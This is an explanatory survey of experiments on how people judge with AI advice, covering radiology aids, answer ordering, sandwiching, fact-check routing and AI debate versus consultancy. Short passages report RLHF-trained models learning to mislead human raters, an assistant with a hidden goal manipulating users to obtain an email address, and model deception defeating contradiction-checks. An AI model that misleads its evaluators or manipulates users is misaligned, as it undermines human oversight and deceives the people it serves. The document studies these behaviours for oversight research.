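An aid can also look useful because radiologists become more willing to recall women in general. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested an aid on old mammograms from women who later developed cancer, some with only minimal signs of it. With the aid, radiologists recalled 30.7 percent of these faint cancers instead of 22.3 percent, but their recalls of healthy women also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent. The gap between the two rates barely widened, from 5.4 points to 6.8. Recalling between a fifth and a quarter of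 the women at random would have done almost as well. Many of the changes from "healthy" to "recall" were correct, but they don't show that the radiologists had learned to recognize these cancers.

Some evidence from ordinary practice agrees with Taplin's result. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2015) reports that, among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without such aids, a given radiologist tended to miss more cancers with the software. But the radiologists read different women's X-rays with and without it, so the comparison can't show whether the software changed the verdict on any particular X-ray.

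### Counting the changes one by one

In the endoscopy experiment by Roser and colleagues, a larger share of the non-experts' changes than of the experts' were helpful.

| Change | AI's advice | Non-experts | Experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Right | 70 | 16 | 86 |
| Wrong to right | Wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Right to wrong | Wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right to wrong | Right | 6 | 5 | 11 |
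| All changes | | 95 | 27 | 122 |
| Share helpful | | 78% | 63% | 75% |

The experts made only 27 changes, so the gap between 78 and 63 percent could be chance. The paper lists four experts among the 22 doctors but attributes 282 of the 1,034 pairs of verdicts to them, about as many as six doctors would produce.

Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a right answer that the AI supported. They suggest the cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a machine's advice even when it is good. The evidence is thin, with only five such changes by experts and six by non-experts. Experts abandoned their answer in 5 of the 183 cases (3 percent) where they and the AI were both right, and ordinary wavering could easily produce that many changes.

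Aversion would be easier to see where the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer. Experts kept their wrong answer in 41 of 57 such cases (72 percent) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62 percent). Experts also gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 5 of 18 cases, so they followed the AI 28 percent of the time whether it was right or wrong. Non-experts followed it 38 percent of the time when it was right and 29 percent when it was wrong. An expert's decision to switch therefore gave an overseer no information beyond the AI's own record, although with so few cases, experts may still have had a modest ability to tell good advice from bad.

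The doctors would have done better by always following the AI. They were right in 74 percent of cases with its help, and it was right in 85 percent. Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust would have made another 16 percent or so of the verdicts correct. They count the 165 correct suggestions the doctors failed to follow but don't subtract the 55 cases where the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, so the true gain would have been about 11 points. RSNA, the North American radiology society, publicized a 2025 mammography study with a similar pattern. Radiologists performed better with AI than without it, but Jeremy Wolfe points out in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the AI alone did better still.

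The endoscopists became more confident both when they made a helpful change (from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 9) and when they made a harmful one (from 2.8 to 3.8), so their confidence would not have helped an overseer find the harmful changes. The AI's highlighting of suspicious tissue on the video, which was sometimes steady and sometimes flickered, was more useful. It was steady in 82 percent of the successful corrections that Roser and colleagues analysed, but in only 37.5 percent of the mistaken ones. An overseer could use a signal like this to choose which changed verdicts to check, even without knowing the right answers.

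### How skill affects the meaning of a change

A skilled judge makes fewer errors for the adviser to correct. Suppose an AI is right on a share a of yes/no cases, the judge alone is right on a share j, and their errors are independent. When the AI contradicts the judge, the probability that the AI is right is:

a(1 − j) / [a(1 − j) + j(1 − a)]

An AI that is 85 percent accurate is right in 79 percent of its disagreements with a judge who is 60 percent accurate, but in only 23 percent of those with a judge who is 95 percent accurate. If both judges switch to the AI's answer without regard to whether it is right, most of the weaker judge's switches will correct errors, while most of the stronger judge's will introduce them.

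Job titles can be a poor guide to who uses the AI's advice well. Working alone, the endoscopy experts were right 71 percent of the time and the non-experts 68 percent, so the AI was right about equally often when it contradicted either group (76 and 78 percent). The non-experts improved more because they were more selective about when they switched to the AI's answer, and with AI the two groups were equally accurate.

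Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant was to judge three examinations of arms or hands from a set of 21. They first looked for disease or injury without AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It labelled one abnormal examination normal with 99.3 percent confidence.

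| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said the AI's diagnosis changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Change in accuracy, AI right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy, AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Change in accuracy, all examinations | +4.4 points | +7.5 points |

The qualified radiographers changed their minds less often than the students, gained about as much from right advice and lost less than half as much from wrong advice. Applying the formula for helpful changes to the overall gains and switching rates, about 57 percent of the students' changes were helpful, compared with about 69 percent of the qualified radiographers'. In the endoscopy experiment, by contrast, the non-experts had a larger share of helpful changes than the experts. An overseer therefore can't assume that changes by senior staff are more or less trustworthy without measuring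 them.

The 57 and 69 percent figures are rough estimates. The switching rates are self-reported. The accuracy figures compare first answers about single images with final answers about whole examinations. A fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another, so seeing the remaining images could have raised accuracy even if the AI had not helped. Also, 43 percent of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

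Studies of working radiologists also suggest that specialists have less to gain. In an evaluation of an AI workflow for breast screening, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), general radiologists got most of the benefit, and breast specialists' cancer detection rate did not change significantly. The specialists' average may still combine equal numbers of helpful and harmful changes, as the average in the British trial did.

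### Whether to answer before seeing the advice

An overseer can see whether AI advice changed a judge's verdict only if the judge also gives an unaided one. Asking for the unaided verdict first also affects how the judge uses the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answers.

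The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Most of the findings were absent, and everyone agreed that they were, but even where the radiologists had disagreed with the AI, they revised 5 percent of their answers. The endoscopists adopted the AI's answer in about a third of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

Fogliato and colleagues estimated how much the AI influenced the radiologists who saw it immediately, although that group gave no unaided answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60 percent or more with a red triangle. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be similar apart from the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI immediately reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI reported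 25 and 40 percent, a gap of 15 points. This second group rarely revised its answers, so most of its gap probably came from real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is therefore a better measure of the triangle's influence than the full 28 points.

The triangles influenced people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw it immediately were right 96 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 percent, respectively. Across all findings, radiologists were 91 percent accurate when they saw the AI immediately and 90 percent accurate when they answered first, while the AI alone was 94 percent accurate. With 19 people, differences this small are uncertain, but they suggest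 that answering first protected radiologists somewhat from bad advice and also made them benefit less from good advice.

Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on only 17 percent of the X-rays, compared with 36 percent in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in the other group. This is a serious drawback if an overseer counts on disagreement with the AI to prompt a further check, though some radiologists never asked for second opinions and the margins of error are wide.

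An earlier study also found that people who answer first can be slow to accept help. Eight radiologists in Chicago rated 300 breast cases, looked at a computer's marks, and then rated the cases again. They dismissed 70 percent of the correct marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*.

Doctors were more willing to revise their answers after a language model gave them reasons. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues recruited 70 American doctors to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour. A specially instructed version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis, set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and discussed the case if the doctor wanted. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the others first answered using ordinary references such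 as medical databases and then consulted the AI.

In a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, doctors who consulted the AI before answering scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent, then 82 percent after consulting it. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

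Doctors who answered first and then consulted the AI improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The improvements were also larger on average, adding 102 points in total, on a scale of four points per case, while the declines took away 13. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of this gain may have come from looking at the case a second time.

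The AI's second opinions were also less independent than they seemed. The doctors pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and the AI often repeated them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore receive what looked like independent confirmation. An overseer can prevent this by sending the AI only the case and keeping the judge's first answer in a separate record.

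Over-reliance is hard to compare between the two orders because researchers can count changes of mind only when people answer before seeing the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which researchers planted errors in the AI's advice to radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they went along with the error in 65 of 180 cases (36 percent). When they read the X-ray first, they gave up a correct first impression for the AI's error in 61 of 180 (34 percent). These similar figures don't establish that order makes no difference, because the 65 cases may include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, whereas the 61 are all changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

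AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps in the same study reduced both rates by about half, and that among junior radiologists who saw the AI first, the rate fell from 41.7 to 20 percent. In the radiography experiment, heatmaps made participants less accurate on abnormal examinations until they also saw the AI's diagnosis. A heatmap may help someone notice that the AI relied on the wrong part of the image, but it doesn't show the right answer.

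Whether it is worth having judges answer before they see the AI's advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the veterinary experiment, answering first lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 4 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held generally, showing the advice immediately would produce more right answers unless the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. But the overseer would then have no unaided verdicts to compare. Asking for a first answer on a random sample of cases would supply some, but the sample would probably understate how often the AI changes verdicts on the other cases, where judges see its advice before committing to an answer.

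## Experiments with AI-assisted evaluators of AI answers

Unlike radiologists who use an AI adviser to judge a patient's scan, raters at an AI company are usually judging something an AI system wrote, sometimes on a subject they know little about. Researchers have therefore tested whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do but often makes mistakes.

### People who outscored their assistant

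In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, using a design called "sandwiching" that Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers pick a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers with help from the AI but not from experts. The researchers then check the answers with experts or an answer key.

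The participants answered four-option questions from two collections. MMLU contains school, university and professional exam questions. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. They could question a chatbot in any way they liked. Afterwards, without the chatbot, they answered other questions from the same collection.

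| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants did much better with the chatbot than alone, and about ten points better than the chatbot at its best. But only four people worked on each task. Bowman and colleagues had dropped a fifth person from each group for scoring too well alone (84 and 89 percent). The design calls for people who need help, but dropping these two also removed the participants least likely to benefit from it. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer could not offer them, though their accuracy hardly rose as they went along.

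The chatbot raised confidence more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent. When the researchers pooled the four participants' answers, the group was almost certain of 84 answers out of 100, but only 81 percent of those were right.

Participants described several ways of testing the chatbot. They asked for individual facts before showing it the whole question. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, each in a new conversation, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. If these methods produced the gain, people can supervise a system that knows more than they do by questioning it well.

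Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. In the same data, participants sent more messages on exam questions they ended up getting wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce a score close to the participants' 75.4 percent. Someone who scores 57.2 percent on four-option questions might know 43 percent of the answers and guess the others. If they keep the answers they know and take the chatbot's answers to the other questions, and the chatbot is right on 57.2 percent of those, they will score 75.6 percent.

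The calculation generously assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer correctly and that the chatbot does no worse on the others. Long conversations may also be a sign of hard questions. So the reanalysis doesn't prove that participants deferred to the chatbot, but it shows that they could have achieved the exam result without any skill at catching its mistakes. On the reading questions, however, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result, and the same calculation gives only 72 percent, almost five points below the actual score. Checking quotations against the story may have helped participants there.

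It matters which explanation is right because deferring in this way helps only while the evaluator knows things that the AI doesn't. As AI systems learn more, that advantage shrinks, and an evaluator who can't spot the AI's errors can no longer improve on its judgment.

### A model that was right three times in four

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, talked to a language model, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each person three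 questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, which means that at least 61 percent of the changed verdicts were right. Participants would have reached 75 percent if they had accepted the model's original answer every time.

Because participants gave probabilities, Recchia and colleagues could also measure how far each conversation moved them. They used log-odds, which for a probability p are:

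log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 75 percent has 1.1, and 90 percent has 2.2. This scale is useful because a piece of evidence should move everyone by the same amount, wherever they start. Evidence that is three times as likely to appear when an answer is right as when it is wrong should add ln 3, or 1.1, to the log-odds that the answer is right.

Participants moved towards the model's original answer by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who began at 50 percent, these shifts would lead to 82 percent and 69 percent. Participants could therefore tell the two cases apart to some extent. A person who learned only the model's answer, and knew that it was right three times in four, should have moved by 1.1 in both cases. But when the model was wrong, participants still treated the conversation as evidence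 favoring its answer by more than two to one.

The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of them right. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, so the participant only had to agree. In 40 others, the participant noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. The remaining 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

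Participants also made errors by resisting the model. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 103 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. So when a participant's final answer contradicted the model's original one, the participant was right only about 41 percent of the time. An overseer who saw only the two answers should have chosen the model's. Recchia and colleagues add that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

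Half of the participants, chosen at random, read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They moved less towards its original answer than the others did (1.07 against 1.60) and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The comparison of accuracy on those cases alone was unplanned, so this result needs repeating. Over all the questions, participants who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the final probabilities given by those who read both arguments were less accurate. The model was usually right, so people who trusted it less were less sure of many correct answers.

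The researchers offered a £6 bonus to any participant whose way of questioning the model raised accuracy on new questions by ten points when an AI imitated it. The offer made no detectable difference, and nobody earned the bonus. One participant who held particularly long conversations came close, perhaps because the AI imitating them had more room to reconsider its answers.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

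The participants might have caught more errors with more time and a way to check the model's answers. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right on 75 percent of the questions.

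Some of the freelancers, chosen at random, also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list didn't help. Those who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even on the questions where that answer was wrong. This also happened among the freelancers in a later wave who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. A freelancer who found support for any claim in GPT-4's explanation may have counted it as support for the conclusion. The web may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case someone who had never seen its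 answer might have got them wrong too.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50 and 58. The freelancers' scores clustered around GPT-4's own 75 percent. Ten people provide only weak evidence, but seeing the answer first may hold back good researchers as well as help poor ones. That possibility matters to an overseer who combines several raters' verdicts, because raters who have all seen the same answer may share its errors.

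### Critics, and answers that win approval

GPT-4 had no special training for helping people find its mistakes. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model named CriticGPT to point out errors in computer code, which they described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT alone. Critics that report more real bugs also tend to report more imaginary ones, and people helped weed those out.

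Training can also make errors harder to find. That same year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. This common training method rewards a model for answers that people approve of, even when those answers are wrong. People with limited time approved more of the model's wrong answers after this training, although the model had not become better at the task.

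Later experiments have mostly tested other kinds of help, with advisers that weren't rewarded for deceiving the people they advised. Even so, the way advice is selected can slightly favor deception. For example, Jain and colleagues' fact-checker wrote many reports on each sentence, and raters saw the one that a model of trained raters' preferences scored highest.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

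Before showing any reports to their raters, Jain and colleagues tested a way of combining people and AI in which neither sees the other's verdict. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. Where confidence was above 62 percent, they accepted the AI's verdict. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority vote of unaided raters.

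The AI was right on 87.7 percent of all the sentences and the average rater on 75.1 percent. On the 280 uncertain sentences, though, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. The benefit of routing cases in this way is:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The overall gain here is 14.6 percent of the cases times 10.8 points, or 1.6 points, which raises total accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The gain is small because the AI was confident, and usually right, about most sentences. It may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the 62 percent threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences.

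The method works only if the AI's confidence falls when its accuracy does, and people's accuracy falls less on the same cases. If both hold, an overseer can give the unaided human verdict priority when the AI is uncertain, even though the AI is more accurate overall.

### Evidence without a conclusion

The AI's advice is least reliable on the cases it passes to people. To find out whether raters should see that advice, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's report. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45 percent figure follows from the other results.

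| What the raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Quoted evidence alone helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the fact-checker sometimes found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion, so raters who saw only the sources could still draw the right one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters considerably more accurate when the AI was right, but about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. When raters saw only the verdict, the loss in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, so adding reasoning or a confidence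 score seems to make a wrong verdict more misleading.

A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the report with reasoning and verdicts. Every group with AI help had read that the information could be misleading, but this warning did not prevent over-reliance either.

If raters responded in the same way to other sentences, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would be more accurate than those who saw only evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. The AI was right more often than that over all 1,918 sentences. But an overseer would gain little from showing raters the AI's verdicts on the easy sentences, because the AI alone was more accurate overall than any group of raters, with or without help.

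In another condition, which Jain and colleagues compare to a one-round debate, raters saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They were right 64.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored the reports. The fact-checker also had no training in arguing for both sides. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read opposing arguments did better on the model's errors, but they could also question the model afterwards.

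### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues got their best result by keeping the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise using the majority vote of raters who had quoted evidence. This gave 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 89.3 percent for the same procedure with unaided raters. But some of the two-point difference may be due to practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round of the project and the aided votes came from a later round that was open to earlier participants.

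A further round supports that suspicion. Unaided raters were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1, and on 74.1 percent of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3 in the second round. Showing raters evidence no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. With routing, total accuracy was 90.5 percent with raters who saw evidence and 90.3 percent with unaided raters.

The most complete report, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered experienced raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Here an overseer should have preferred the unaided verdict. Less experienced raters had shown no such loss, so an overseer who tests a form of help on new raters should repeat the test once they have experience.

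These raters were not experts, and the fact-checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, so the results may differ with expert raters or a newer model.

### Questions on which people rarely correct the AI

Fact-checking single sentences may suit people unusually well because they can search the web. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on science, logic, long texts, facts and deceptive behavior by AI systems. They compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions they used for routing, the model answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the people's majority vote was correct on 49.9 percent.

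People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so an overseer who always knew which to believe could have raised the model's score by at most about nine points. The best routing rule that Xu and colleagues tested raised it by 0.4 points, or about four questions in 952, which could easily be chance.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help, especially on the deception questions, which asked people to read transcripts of an AI assistant at work and say whether its behavior was suspicious. A useful confidence score should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Xu and colleagues tried 39 scores on the deception questions, and none ranked the right answer higher much more than half the time, so they were little better than chance. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fix this, because they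 contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

The content of a case may be a better guide. In one set of transcripts, an assistant with a hidden goal tried to manipulate the user. People caught social tricks that the model missed, such as steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the model detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as study materials. An overseer might therefore send possible manipulation to people and possible technical attacks to an AI. But Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading through the disagreements and did not test such a rule on new cases.

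One study tested two forms of help on questions where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent.

Most of that gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The model got only 38 percent of the questions right, but those account for about two thirds of the gain. According to Xu and colleagues, people also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

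The comparison group's score of 28.4 percent was not quite unaided, because participants could use the web and even other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The experiment therefore measured the effect of these particular suggestions rather than of AI advice in general. When three people's answers were combined by majority vote, the gain was smaller, from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, and could have been due to chance.

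In the other form of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, passed the rest to a person and combined the answers. This worked on some factual and reading questions but failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. The smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and none addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. If the AI leaves out the question that matters, a person can answer all the others correctly without improving the final judgment.

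### Help that removes the corrections

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a larger study. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions related to AI safety, on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so perfectly routing each question to whichever was right would have reached 78 percent.

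The researchers again tried showing people candidate answers and dividing questions into parts. This time, people saw three answers from Sonnet in random order, and Gemini divided the questions. The table gives the accuracy of the groups of three. Each row compares people with the model that advised them, though that model's right and wrong answers came from a separate run.

| Form of help | All questions | Change where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
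|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Question divided into parts (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Because the candidate answers lowered overall accuracy, fewer than half of the changed group verdicts can have been right. The same figures imply that at most about 58 percent of the changed verdicts on the divided questions were right.

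Leaving out the model's ranking and confidence did not solve the problem. In one set of questions about lying by AI systems, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its three candidates was right. When people chose one of the candidates in those cases, they picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, even though they couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. Presumably, people also found Sonnet's wrong first choices the most plausible.

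The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The adviser could not search the web for those questions, which may explain part of the loss. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups with candidate answers correctly judged 81.2 percent, missing almost twice as many unsafe plans, although they did better than unaided groups on safe plans.

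These comparisons are only observational, but the loss on the model's errors appeared with two different models and two different forms of help. Jain and colleagues found a similar loss when they showed raters the reasoning and verdicts.

Routing did not recover the missing corrections. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

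When a model was wrong, a group of unaided people was more likely than a second model to be right, because the people's errors were less closely tied to the first model's. On a scale where 0 means that two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, people and a model scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60. An overseer who wants to keep this advantage should collect people's verdicts before showing them any of the model's advice.

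## Experiments with one AI adviser and with two that disagree

Most of these evaluators heard from a single AI adviser, so nobody argued against it when it was wrong. A second adviser that defends the opposite answer might supply the missing counterargument, and a verdict that changes after the judge hears both might deserve more trust. Arguments for both sides helped Recchia and colleagues' participants with the model's errors, but did not help Jain and colleagues' raters.

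### The same question in consultancy and in debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about American policy in the 1970s was true. In one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. In the other, it paid for exploratory research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable. The researchers counted the first statement as true.

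In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one of the statements and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers assign it the false statement half the time. In those cases, a judge who has never heard of Concorde may read three rounds of argument that commercial supersonic flight never worked, and may not think to ask about particular aircraft.

In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing statements. Here one of them pointed out that the United States prohibited civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973 and that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't really exist. A judge who knows nothing about aviation has a specific fact that the second debater must explain away. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 because they hoped it would be easier to refute a lie than to lie convincingly.

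However, the first debater's own dates put the ban three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, so a careful judge could fairly doubt that there was a market to constrain. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Some of the changes they count as harmful may have been reasonable.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped weaker judges in that situation, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But a hidden text is an unusually simple advantage, because a debater can share it by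 quoting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and included tasks with no hidden text. Debate did not consistently do better on those tasks than letting the judge answer alone.

### Verdicts before and after

Two later experiments recorded each person's verdict before and after hearing the advisers, so the changes can be counted. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream scientific beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a factual claim was true, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the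 advisers and cited scientific sources.

Accuracy among judges with mainstream beliefs rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent after debate but fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent after consultancy. Skeptical judges improved with both, from 62.0 to 69.0 percent after debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent after consultancy. The difference between the skeptics' two final scores could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues analysed responses from 507 people recruited online about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as the advisers. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. But the debate group had more errors to correct at the start, and the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

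In the debate group, 19 of the 23 changed verdicts (83 percent) were helpful, but that figure is probably too high. Two other groups in the study also read a debate and judged again before starting a discussion, and only 21 of 28 (75 percent) and 18 of 32 (56 percent) of their changes were helpful. The table combines all three groups. The counts follow from the percentages the researchers published.

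| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Changes that were helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 48% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 47% |

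In both experiments, people corrected their wrong answers about as often with one consultant as with two debaters, but they gave up far fewer right answers with the debaters. In a debate, one adviser always defends the right answer, so a judge who starts out right hears reasons to keep it. When a single consultant argues for the wrong answer, the judge hears no one argue against it.

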